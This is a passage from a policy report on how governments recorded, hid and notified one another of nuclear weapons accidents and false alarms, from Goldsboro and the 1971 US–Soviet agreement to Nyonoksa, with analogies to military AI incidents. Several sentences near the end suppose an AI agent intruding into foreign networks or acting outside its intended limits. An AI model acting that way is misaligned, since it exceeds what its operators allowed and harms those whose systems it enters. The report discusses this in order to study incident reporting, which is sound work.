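Even minor entries can be useful. The first entry in the 1967 document describes a crew lowering an inert training bomb from an aircraft without disconnecting its arming wires. The wires came out, and the bomb ran through its firing sequence. The agency had heard of very similar accidents on three occasions. The mistake was harmless because the bomb contained no explosives. But Harold Agnew, later head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Schlosser that in 1960 he had watched a crew at a NATO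 base pull the arming wires out of a real atomic bomb while unloading it.

#### Accidents missing from the official list

Definitions do not explain every omission. In January 1961 a fighter on alert at Lakenheath, an American air base in England, accidentally dropped its fuel tanks on the runway, and the fuel caught fire beneath a hydrogen bomb. Schlosser writes that flames engulfed the bomb and that both governments denied that the accident had happened. The 1967 document has an entry that seems to describe the same fire. It reports that part of the bomb's casing melted but that its explosives were undamaged. A burning nuclear weapon should have met the official definition of an accident, but the Lakenheath fire is not among the 32.

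Maggelet and Oskins point to four failed missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962. The Department told the press about at least two of them at the time, and Time magazine covered them, but they are missing from the official list. Leaving them out could not have kept them secret, so carelessness or disagreement over what counts as an accident is a likelier explanation.

The Department sometimes hid the locations of the overseas accidents that it did list. In July 1956 a bomber crashed into a building at Lakenheath where the Air Force was storing nuclear bombs. *The Broken Arrow Project*, a collection of accident records, shows that the official summary gave the location only as an "overseas base". People who lived nearby could have read the summary without learning that the accident had happened near them.

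Schlosser objects that 16 of the 32 official accidents could never have led to a nuclear explosion, because the bombs were incomplete or contained no nuclear material. He calls the total "completely arbitrary". That is somewhat unfair, because accidents can be dangerous without a nuclear explosion. Those at Palomares and Thule contaminated land and ice. But his complaint shows why a single published total is a poor guide to safety, since readers also need to know what was left out of the count.

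#### Britain's list

In 2003, the British Ministry of Defence released brief details of accidents involving its nuclear weapons since 1960. In one of them, in Wiltshire in 1987, a lorry in a nuclear convoy slid off an icy road. The ministry has maintained that no accident with a British weapon has released radioactive material.

Britain's list covers British weapons, so an accident with an American bomb in England could be missing from both countries' lists. The 1961 fire at Lakenheath appears to be missing from both. Governments that share a military AI system could leave the same gap if the supplier and the user each consider the other responsible for reporting a failure.

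### The case for secrecy and its cost to safety

The Department says it neither confirms nor denies in order to keep useful information from enemies, strengthen deterrence, and protect weapons from sabotage and terrorism. These reasons make sense for a working weapon whose location is uncertain. Knowing which bunker held the bombs would make it easier for a thief to plan a theft, and an enemy that could not tell which ships and aircraft were armed would have to worry about all of them.

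Schlosser, a critic of secrecy, still said in Salon's *Eric Schlosser* (2013) that the inner workings of the weapons and certain details of strategy should stay secret. In 1961, William Stevens, a leading safety engineer at Sandia, worried that the military's training manuals were thorough enough to help someone inside the armed forces set off a weapon without permission. He recommended fewer copies with less detail.

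These reasons for secrecy are much weaker for past accidents, especially old ones. People near Goldsboro knew where the bombs had landed, and by 2013 the aircraft's mission was long over and the bomb's design was obsolete. Schlosser concluded from his requests that officials often classified documents to spare their organisations embarrassment. He had an interest in that conclusion, having spent years fighting for the papers, but the denial of the Lakenheath fire is hard to explain otherwise.

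#### What the safety engineers knew

The most serious charge is that secrecy kept accident reports from the people whose job was to prevent accidents. Schlosser describes Stevens and his colleague Bob Peurifoy as Sandia's two leading safety engineers during the Cold War. He says they had never seen the 1967 document until he showed it to them, and that it greatly upset them. According to Nextgov, the Pentagon had considered hundreds of the incidents too minor to mention to Sandia's safety staff. These incidents included smoke pouring from a warhead after a short circuit and a warhead blown off its missile when corrosion set off explosive bolts.

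Sandia's staff helped investigate the major crashes, and the laboratory had ordered the 1970 study of significant events. But its engineers seem to have lacked reports of routine incidents, which could have shown them how crews actually handled the bombs. They also lacked basic facts about operations. Schlosser says that in the 1950s nobody consulted the designers when the military began taking weapons out of their bunkers and loading them onto aircraft on alert, where fire and electrical faults were much more likely.

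Companies that supply AI models to classified networks might likewise never learn that soldiers are using a model in a way the companies had not tested.

#### Sixteen years to ground a weapon

Better data would not have been enough to get safety problems fixed. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems and needed to be repaired or retired. According to the National Security Archive's account of Stevens's history of the laboratory, officials mostly delayed. Sandia's staff began showing them a board of weapon parts that had been burned and crushed in tests, and some defence officials reacted angrily because they saw it as a challenge to their management.

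In the 1980s senior officials were still avoiding questions about one of the weapons at issue, the warhead on a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. When Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia in April 1989, Peurifoy told him about the problem. The laboratory directors testified to Congress, and The Washington Post published the story. By the end of 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

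Secrecy was harmful in this case because it kept the dispute inside the organisations that had an interest in letting it drop. The engineers had repeatedly presented good evidence, much as the military had known for years about the weakness in Patriot's Mode 4. The engineers needed someone outside the program who could demand an answer. Schlosser argues that there should have been a reliable way to expose such problems, rather than a senator's chance visit.

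#### Access today

Stevens later tried to share the lessons more widely within the nuclear program by writing his history for as many government specialists as possible, but Sandia classified it higher than he had intended. He then wrote a shorter version, which the Department of Energy, the owner of the weapons laboratories, also classified as secret. The public received a censored copy only after the National Security Archive requested it in 2014 and waited years.

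Modern weapons are much safer than those of the 1960s, as Schlosser acknowledges. It is harder to establish whether their designers now see every relevant incident. The Air Force can appoint a Department of Energy representative to an accident investigation, and it has separate channels for reporting defective equipment. But the laboratories that design the weapons are not on the minimum distribution list for the Air Force's classified nuclear safety reports. The Air Force's safety lawyers must approve the release of any privileged report to an outside agency.

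## The 1971 US–Soviet accidents agreement and the 1986 notification convention

Sandia's own engineers never heard about many nuclear weapons accidents. Since 1971, however, the United States has had a duty to tell Moscow immediately about the most dangerous kind, and the Soviet Union accepted the same duty. In 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor disaster, both countries also joined a wider treaty under which governments warn each other of accidents that may send radiation across a border.

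### The 1971 agreement, article by article

The two governments signed the accidents agreement in Washington on 30 September 1971. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) has nine short articles.

Article 1 of the 1971 agreement commits each side to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. Neither side can inspect the other's safeguards.

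Article 2 of the 1971 agreement requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The side that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage.

Article 3 requires a government to give immediate notice when its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. A government may therefore have to report something it did not cause.

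Article 4 requires each side to give the other advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. This is the agreement's only routine duty, and it applies whether or not either side sees a risk of war.

Article 5 covers all other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act in a way that makes the other less likely to misinterpret its actions. Either side may share or request information, but neither has to.

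The last four articles are procedural. Urgent messages go mainly over the hot line between the two capitals, and less urgent ones can go by any channel. The two sides consult on problems and possible amendments. The agreement took effect on signature and has no end date.

The agreement does not define "immediately" in minutes or list what a notice must contain. It has no procedure for settling disputes over whether one side should have sent a notice, and does not require either government to tell its allies, its legislature or the public.

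#### Why both governments signed

According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States reasoned that even with elaborate precautions, a technical malfunction, human error, unauthorised act or misread incident could conceivably start a nuclear war. Early in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the delegations found they shared this worry. They set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hot line.

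The accidents agreement was easier to finish than limits on the weapons themselves because neither side had to give up a weapon or reveal how many it had. A country that set off a bomb by mistake would also have a strong interest in convincing its rival that it was a mistake, so the duty to warn mostly matched what a sensible government would do anyway. According to the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), President Nixon decided in August that American negotiators could conclude the agreement without waiting for the rest of the talks, once they had consulted allies and Congress.

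Soviet motives are less well documented. American negotiators later recalled that the Soviets also wanted joint action against any third nuclear power that tried to provoke a war. Washington took this to mean China and refused. In the preamble, the two governments declared that the agreement was "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country".

### What the threshold leaves out

Article 2 of the 1971 agreement requires notice only if an incident involves a possible detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The government that had the accident decides whether both conditions are met. US forces would call such an event a Nucflash. The 32 accidents on the official American list are Broken Arrows, which by definition create no risk of war, so probably none of them would have required a message to Moscow.

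Article 2 would not have applied to a lost bomb such as the one that fell into the sea off Palomares in 1966, because nobody expected it to explode on the seabed and the Soviet Union had no reason to mistake its loss for an attack. The United States would also have had a good reason to stay silent, since a notice could have led Soviet ships to join the search.

Article 2, like the ordinary mishap system, does little to get near misses reported. If the Goldsboro bomb had exploded, American commanders might have mistaken the blast for a Soviet attack and put their forces on alert, and Moscow would have needed to know why. But the bomb did not explode, and by the time engineers understood how close it had come, there was nothing left for Moscow to misread.

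The theft of a warhead does not in itself involve a possible detonation, but Article 2 might apply later if the thieves seemed able to set the weapon off and someone might blame the wrong country. The owner would then have to admit to its main rival that it had lost a nuclear weapon, probably while it still hoped to recover it quietly. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe a 1984 Senate resolution that listed terrorists with nuclear arms among the ways a war could start. Its sponsors, Sam Nunn and John Warner, wanted new centres through which the two governments could, among other things, keep in close contact during such an incident.

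#### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Article 3 covers false alarms, and several incidents show how it worked in practice. On 9 November 1979 the computers of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without Carter aboard.

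The cause was software that simulated a Soviet attack and had passed from a test into the live display. NORAD could not reproduce exactly how this happened.

It is unclear whether Article 3 required a notice. A computer had displayed missiles that did not exist, but the satellites and radars had detected no unidentified objects, and the agreement has no clause for false displays. Washington apparently sent no warning, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter on 14 November after reading American press reports. He called the alert "fraught with a tremendous danger".

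The United States did not reply until 4 December, when a State Department official well below the secretary delivered its response. In it, the US government called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply's wording gratuitously insulting. He had warned colleagues that false alerts were not rare and said he found the complacency about them disturbing. Neither government is known to have cited the 1971 agreement.

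NORAD's computers produced three more false alerts in May and June 1980. The Pentagon said a faulty 46-cent chip caused the June alerts by putting 2s in place of zeros in routine messages. Screens showed first two and then 200 missiles launched from submarines, and bomber crews started their engines. When the Soviet ambassador asked about the alerts, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told him that human judgement kept such signals from creating a danger of war.

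Journalists asked whether Soviet officers could see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule this out. American officials judged the risk of war by how much they trusted their own safeguards, but that risk also depended on what Soviet officers saw and believed. A government that is confident in its own people will usually conclude that a false alarm was harmless and that it has nothing to report.

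The Soviet Union does not seem to have done any better. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount that on 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missile launches, and a single officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the alarm to his superiors. There is no public sign that the Soviet Union notified the United States of the false alarm.

### Making notice fast enough

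The hot line opened in August 1963 as a teletype link for typed messages. The Department of Defense paper *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, written in late 1976 or early 1977, describes how the Americans used it.

The president had to approve each message, directly or through the secretary of state, the secretary of defence or the national security adviser. The White House then sent the text to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon by secure fax, teletype, telephone or courier. Before releasing it, the duty officer had to call the White House to confirm that the text was authentic and that the president had approved it. Operators then sent it to Moscow in English. If the president approved two or three sentences during an emergency conference call, they could reach the Moscow terminal within five minutes. According to the paper, the Americans did not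 know how the message then got to Brezhnev, though experience suggested that delivery was very quick.

Translation was slower, taking American staff about ten minutes for a typical official message from Moscow and Soviet staff presumably about as long. A short warning could therefore take a quarter of an hour to become readable. In 1979, Brzezinski believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

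The two governments reduced the delay with a protocol signed on 30 September 1976, which took effect six months later. It replaced drafted text with a code word and a number. The word, ATOM, signaled immediate notice under the 1971 agreement, and the number identified the kind of emergency. Each side already held the full text of all six messages, so nobody had to write or translate anything.

| Message | Situation | What the full text adds |
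|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a possible nuclear detonation | Details follow |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | A request for urgent clarification |
| ATOM 333 | Someone or something has interfered with warning systems or their communications | A request for urgent clarification |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon beyond national territory, or may do so | Details follow |
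| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the receiver's actions could be misread | A request for urgent clarification |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender's actions could be misread | Details follow |

A government that receives one of the three requests must urgently send any appropriate information it has. In the other three cases, it replies with as much information as it considers necessary. ATOM 444 filled a gap, because Article 4 had covered only planned launches, not missiles that go off course. But the country that launched the missile still decides whether to send the message.

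The codes saved time on drafting and translation, but under the American procedures someone still had to reach the president for a decision before a duty officer could send a single number. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced the protocol's first publication, more than 45 years after the signing.

#### The risk reduction centres

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry. The centres began work in April 1988 and could send each other documents and graphics by satellite.

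The centres carry the advance launch notices required by Article 4 of the 1971 agreement. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1987) does not include Article 2 accident notices in the centres' original list, so the hot line remained the main route for those. Either side may also send other messages through the centres as a gesture of goodwill. All messages are confidential unless both governments agree otherwise.

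This was much less than Nunn and Warner had wanted. They had proposed centres where officials could discuss nuclear forces and manage incidents together. American negotiators suggested several roles for the centres, including sending notices of military exercises, but CIA reports cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov indicate that the Soviet side insisted that they handle only nuclear matters. The result was a reliable channel for messages with round-the-clock staff, who now test the line with a human contact every two hours.

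The State Department's centre has been useful for messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised its military alert level after the attacks on New York and Washington. Damage to the Pentagon had disabled the military's own link to Moscow, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Moscow had received no such explanation in November 1979.

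In 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket, as Norway's procedure required, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radar. Russia put its strategic forces on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That seems likely, since the centre belongs to the defence ministry.

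### The submarine K-219

The best-known accident message between the superpowers concerned the Soviet submarine K-219. On 3 October 1986 it was on patrol in the Atlantic, hundreds of miles from Bermuda, with 16 nuclear missiles. According to Peck (2019), in *In 1986 a Russian Submarine with 27 Nuclear Missiles Sank And Exploded*, a seal on one missile tube failed, seawater mixed with the missile's fuel, and the tube exploded. The crew fought the fire and shut down the reactors by hand, but the submarine sank on 6 October.

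The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, sent President Reagan a message about the fire. National Security Archive (2016) dates the notice to 3 October and calls it immediate, but Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1986) for 4 October records a call that day about the message. The diary is the stronger evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time, so Moscow probably took about a day to notify Washington.

The message reached Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS reported the fire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986). Moscow gave assurances that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. Peck writes that the blast had thrown a missile and its warheads into the sea. The assurances, as the newspaper reported them, did not mention this.

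Gorbachev had several reasons to be open. Five months earlier, secrecy over Chernobyl had badly damaged the Soviet Union's reputation, and Reagan wrote in his diary, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The summit in Iceland was a week away. K-219 was also burning in waters that American aircraft patrolled, so the Soviets had little chance of hiding the accident, which in that respect was more like the crash at Thule than the near miss at Goldsboro.

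On the day the submarine sank, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that Reagan had thanked him for the quick information. He proposed telling the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and TASS about the sinking too. The transcript shows that the leaders privately worried that the Americans would salvage code books or parts of the vessel, and the head of the navy reassured them that the design was out of date. Gorbachev asked whether sabotage or cowardice was to blame. The navy's experts expected radioactive material to leak slowly at great depth, and Gorbachev suggested mentioning this in the next statement.

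None of these accounts links the message to the 1971 agreement. Moscow judged a nuclear detonation impossible, so Article 2 did not require a notice, though Article 5 allowed one. The message was therefore probably voluntary.

There is no public record of anyone sending an ATOM message. This is weak evidence that none was sent, because past presidents chose not to reveal how they used the hot line, except for exchanges during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, according to the Department of Defense.

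#### The agreement today

The 1971 agreement was still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. It has no end date, and neither government appears to have announced a withdrawal since then, so it should still bind the United States and Russia in December 2026. France and Britain made similar agreements with Moscow in the 1970s. China and the United States apparently have no equivalent agreement.

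The link between the centres also survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended its last major arms treaty with the United States, New START, in February 2023, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov reported later that year that both sides were still committed to sending notices of ballistic missile launches. A false alarm like those of 1979 would still raise the same legal doubts, but each side would now have a tested way to explain itself.

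### The 1986 notification convention

On 28 April 1986, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear power station. The contamination came from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier, and the Soviet government had not yet told its neighbours. Within months, governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the IAEA. It opened for signature on 26 September, a week before the explosion on the Soviet submarine K-219, and entered into force on 27 October.

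Under Article 1 of the 1986 convention, a country must give notice of an accident that involves one of the listed facilities or activities and has released radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiation safety in another country.

The list begins with "any nuclear reactor wherever located". It also includes nuclear fuel plants, waste facilities, and the transport and storage of fuel and waste. It covers radioactive isotopes used in farming, industry, medicine and related research, or to power objects in space.

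Unlike the civilian AI laws, the convention applies based on the type of equipment, not its purpose, so military facilities are not exempt as such. It covers submarine reactors and reactors that make plutonium for bombs, as well as power companies' reactors.

The 1986 convention's list does not include nuclear weapons. Article 3 says only that countries "may" give notice of other nuclear accidents, to limit the effects of radiation. If a bomber scattered plutonium over a foreign village today, as one did at Palomares, the convention would let the country that owned the bomber decide whether to give notice.

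To narrow this gap, the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) declared that they intended to report accidents involving nuclear weapons too. Britain's declaration, for example, covered military equipment outside the list if an accident had or might have the same effects across a border. These declarations are statements of intent, and no outside body checks whether governments keep to them. They also leave out accidents like Goldsboro, where no radiation could have reached another country unless the bomb had exploded.

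When the duty applies, it is more demanding than the one in the 1971 agreement. A government must promptly tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened and when, and give the exact location where appropriate. It must then provide what it knows about the likely cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather and any protective measures. It can mark this further information as confidential. The IAEA passes the notice on to other governments, whereas notice under the 1971 agreement goes only to the other party.

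### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed several people at a naval missile range near Nyonoksa, a village on Russia's White Sea coast. The defence ministry said that a liquid-fuelled rocket engine had exploded, killing two people, and that there had been no harmful release. The same day, authorities in Severodvinsk, a city about 30 kilometres away, reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice from their website.

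The official account changed over the following weeks. The state nuclear company, Rosatom, announced on 10 August that five of its employees had died while testing an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled engine. Russia's weather service reported that radiation in parts of Severodvinsk had briefly reached four to 16 times normal. Later in August it identified short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum in its samples. Outside specialists took these as evidence of a working reactor, because an ordinary isotope battery would not have produced them.

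Stations run for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which monitors for secret nuclear tests, detected the blast through the ground and the air. But several of the network's radiation stations inside Russia stopped sending data in the days after the explosion. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary. Norway found a tiny amount of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not determine its source.

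In October an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed. Russia has not confirmed this. President Vladimir Putin praised the dead for their work on a weapon he called unmatched but did not name. The design of the device, the cause of the explosion and the total amount of radioactive material released are still secret. Some of the secrecy caused immediate problems. Hospital staff in Arkhangelsk complained that nobody had warned them their patients were contaminated.

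Russia's duty under the convention depended partly on what had exploded. The mandatory part of the convention covers reactors anywhere but isotope power sources only in space. Rosatom's description of an isotope power source for a missile therefore put the accident outside the mandatory part, but the weather service's samples suggested a reactor, which would be covered.

Even if the device was a reactor, Russia could argue that it owed no notice, because the amounts that reached other countries seem to have been too small to matter for safety. That may well be correct, but in the first hours only Russia had the information to judge what might cross the border. The convention also covers releases that "may" cross a border, and a government that waits for proof will give notice too late. Under its 1986 declaration, Russia could have volunteered the information even if the convention did not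 require it. It apparently did not send a formal notice to the IAEA.

### Risk of war and radiation across a border

The two treaties would have treated these events as follows.

| Event | Notice due under the 1971 agreement? | Notice due under the 1986 convention? |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb lost at sea | No | No, though the owner may volunteer it |
| A stolen warhead | Only if it might detonate and lead to war | No, though the owner may volunteer it |
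| The false alarm of November 1979 | Arguable | No |
| The explosion on K-219 | No, on Moscow's assessment | For the reactors, if a release could have mattered to another country; the convention was not yet in force |
| The Nyonoksa explosion | No | Only if a reactor was involved and its release could have mattered abroad |

A government deciding whether an accident could start a war has to predict how its rival will react. It may guess wrong, and the rival cannot easily prove that the government should have given notice. A radiation release is easier to prove because neighbouring countries can measure it. Sweden exposed the Chernobyl accident with instruments meant for its own power station, so governments know they probably cannot hide a large release and have a self-interested reason to report it early.

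The threat of detection was weak at Nyonoksa, where the release was small and Russia controlled some of the best-placed instruments. A radiation detector also would not have revealed that a bomb was missing or that a computer had falsely reported 2,200 missiles.

The two treaties also differ in what governments must reveal. With a message such as ATOM 111, a government can tell a rival what kind of event has happened and control which details follow later. The convention requires the location and likely cause, because neighbours need them to protect people. Governments accepted this fuller disclosure for reactors, which they mostly run openly, but did not extend the duty to their weapons.

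### What would trigger a notice about software

The false alarm of November 1979 was a software failure in a secret military system, so it is the closest of these cases to an AI incident. Moscow learned of it because the story leaked to American newspapers within days. Without the leak, Soviet intelligence might have noticed the fighters and the command aircraft taking off, but it could not have seen the test program that had put false missiles on NORAD's screens.

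One possible trigger for notification would be an effect that another government can see. An AI system that wrongly sends aircraft towards a border, or raises the alert level of a missile force, creates the same danger as the false alarms did. The government responsible could explain what the other side was seeing before deciding whether its software had failed, or why. This would work for software that controls something visible, but not for a model that has been giving analysts bad intelligence for a month.

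The AI failure most like Chernobyl's radioactive plume is one that crosses into someone else's systems. An AI agent might enter a foreign network, or two governments might be running the same faulty model. But the foreign government may have no equivalent of the radiation alarm that alerted Sweden. The first two victims that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had not noticed the intrusions. A military that found in its logs that its own AI had made a similar intrusion could reasonably expect never to be caught, and would also fear that admitting it would look like confessing to spying.

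The 1971 agreement already covers some AI incidents. If an AI agent interfered with an American or Russian missile warning system, Article 3 would require the side that detected the interference to report it to the other side if it could create a risk of war. ATOM 333 is the message for such a report. The side whose agent caused the interference might have no firm duty to disclose that. Article 5 would at most require it to reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, and lets it decide whether to send information.

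Russia and the United States have also tried exchanging notices about software. In 2013 they agreed to use their risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents, so that neither would mistake an intrusion for an attack by the other. They suspended the working group behind the arrangement after Russia's first intervention in Ukraine, according to Russia Matters. The American centre also handles cyber notices for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a body of 57 countries. The centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov figures showing 26 cyber notices across the two arrangements from 2017 to 2022, compared with almost 12,900 under New START.

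The numbers are not a fair measure of how many serious incidents there were, because New START required constant updates on the movement of weapons. They do show that a working channel carries little traffic about software when governments have wide discretion over what to send. The European arrangement was first used when a victim of SolarWinds, a hacking campaign that the United States attributed to Russia, shared evidence about who had attacked it. It would be much harder for a government to report that its own software had acted outside its intended limits, and neither the hot line nor the centres are publicly known to have carried such a report.

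## Telling other governments about military AI incidents

US officials can lawfully tell another government about a secret AI incident if someone with the right authority approves, but they rarely have to. The 1971 agreement with Moscow covers only incidents that could start a nuclear war, and no public agreement requires the United States to report ordinary military AI failures to anyone abroad.

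### Releasing a secret report to an ally

Suppose an American drone on exercise in Norway mistakes a snow-covered Norwegian army lorry for an enemy vehicle, and its operator stops it in time. Norwegian troops will work near the same drones next week. The American report is marked Secret and includes a picture from a classified sensor and a paragraph from an intelligence agency about the Russian vehicle the software was looking for.

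Foreign disclosure is the formal decision to release classified information to another government. The unit would take the report to a foreign disclosure officer, who is trained to make these decisions. The officer would first work out which rules apply. The National Disclosure Policy, which binds the whole US government, covers military information, while separate rules from the director of national intelligence cover intelligence. The report contains both, so it needs two decisions.

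Next, the officer checks whether they have the authority to approve the release. The defence secretary gives the armed services and major commands the power to approve releases, and they pass some of it down to their disclosure officers. For each country, the policy sets the highest classification that officials may release in each of several categories, such as equipment or military operations. If the report is within Norway's limits, the officer can approve it. Otherwise the military has to ask for an exception from the defence secretary, the deputy defence secretary, or an interagency committee that includes the State Department and the armed services.

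The officer also has to apply five tests, which the Department of Defense set out in a 1992 directive. A release must:

- be consistent with US foreign policy towards the country;
- be consistent with US military and security objectives;
- go to a government that will protect the information about as well as the United States does;
- benefit the United States at least as much as the information is worth;
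- contain only what the purpose requires.

A safety warning to Norway should pass all five. The fourth is the least obvious, because the Americans would be revealing a flaw in their own weapon. In return, they would lower the risk of killing an ally's soldiers and could expect the Norwegians to report faults they noticed.

The intelligence paragraph is harder to release because it belongs to another agency, whose consent the disclosure officer generally needs. The agency may have marked the paragraph to forbid any foreign release. It could refuse consent because the paragraph would expose an informant, or it could be slow to answer. The president can overrule the agency, but few near misses on an exercise will reach the president.

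The usual way round such a veto is to sanitise the report by removing whatever reveals a source, a method or a sensitive capability. Intelligence agencies often write a second version of a report for wider circulation, called a tear line because officials once tore the page below the secret part. In this case the Americans might use the tear line to warn that the drone can mistake snow-covered lorries for hostile vehicles, and to advise drivers to stay off certain roads while it is flying. A Norwegian driver needs little more than that, but a Norwegian engineer whose own drones use the same model would need the sensor data, which the Americans removed.

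If the drone belongs to a special access program, the disclosure officer may not know that it exists, so people inside the program would have to start the disclosure process. Technical details of the model may also need an export licence. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American policy, the Commerce Department placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls in June 2026. The controls covered every location outside the United States and foreign nationals inside it, so they applied to allies as well as rivals.

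None of these steps appears to have a public deadline. The 2009 order on classified information provides a shortcut for emergencies by letting an agency head disclose secrets to people who are not normally eligible when there is an imminent threat to life. That would cover a drone in the air over Norwegian troops, but probably not a fault that might kill someone months later.

Many allies have signed agreements to protect American secrets, so they can pass the third test, and their officers often work in the same headquarters as American officers. The US Army could share evidence openly with British investigators in 2003 partly because the two armed forces were already used to exchanging secrets and had the means to do it. China and Russia have no comparable agreement, so a message to either would normally have to leave out classified information or be authorized by the president or someone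 acting for the president.

NSPM-11's plan to share findings on foreign AI with allies does not cover failures of American AI. An allied defence ministry could therefore be told more about faults in Chinese drones than about faults in the American drones flying over its troops.

### Secret warnings to Iran and Russia

The United States sometimes passes secrets to rivals, and in one situation its policy requires it to. In 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, issued a directive on the "duty to warn". An intelligence agency that obtains credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victims, whether or not they are American, or the people responsible for protecting them.

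The directive exempts an agency from warning someone who already knows of the threat, who is a terrorist, or who is in danger only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. The agency can also stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations. A senior official must approve the decision not to warn, and the agency must record it. When an agency does warn someone, it can leave out how it learned of the threat.

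American officials said they followed this policy twice in 2024 with hostile governments. They privately warned Iran of a terrorist threat before Islamic State bombers killed more than 80 people in the city of Kerman on 3 January. In March they warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, and the US embassy publicly told Americans there to avoid concerts. President Vladimir Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall on the edge of Moscow.

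The two warnings show that American agencies can turn secret intelligence into a usable message for a rival within days, but also that the rival may not believe it. Russia had some reason for suspicion, since the United States was arming Ukraine at the time. A rival would be at least as suspicious of a message about a malfunctioning American weapon.

The duty to warn would rarely apply to an AI incident, because it covers only intentional harm. If an American analyst learned that a faulty drone was about to hit a foreign village, the directive would not strictly require a warning, because nobody would be trying to kill the villagers. The duty also applies only before an attack, so it would not require an agency to tell a foreign government why something had already gone wrong. An agency could still choose to warn, with the existing practice as a precedent.

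American and Russian forces in Syria had a closer equivalent. In 2015 the two governments agreed on safety rules for aircrew and a ground communications link in case contact in the air failed. The United States also told Russia where its special forces were, so that Russian aircraft would not bomb them, according to Russia Matters. Those positions are among the most sensitive facts a military has, but American commanders shared them because an accident was likely, the victims would have been their own people, and Russia could prevent it only by knowing where they were.

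### The Incidents at Sea agreement

The best-developed proposal for telling rivals about military AI incidents is based on the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972. In the 1960s, their warships had followed each other at close range, their pilots had flown low over each other's decks, and their ships had occasionally collided.

Much of it consists of rules of conduct. Ships must not interfere with the other side's formations. A ship spying on another must stay far enough away not to endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots must approach with caution.

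The agreement also requires the two navies to exchange information about accidents, which almost no other text in this section does. After a collision or another incident that causes damage, each navy has to give the other appropriate information through the naval attaché, the officer posted to the other side's embassy. This duty is not limited to events that might lead to war, and it covers damage as minor as a scraped hull.

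Finally, the two sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working. There, naval officers can go through the past year's incidents and complain about particular ones in private. Neither government has to admit fault in public. A captain who behaves recklessly also knows that an admiral may have to explain it to the other side. The agreement was still in force in January 2020.

Opinions differ on how much it achieved. It has a good reputation, but the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who wants to copy it, thinks it only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

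### An agreement for autonomous systems

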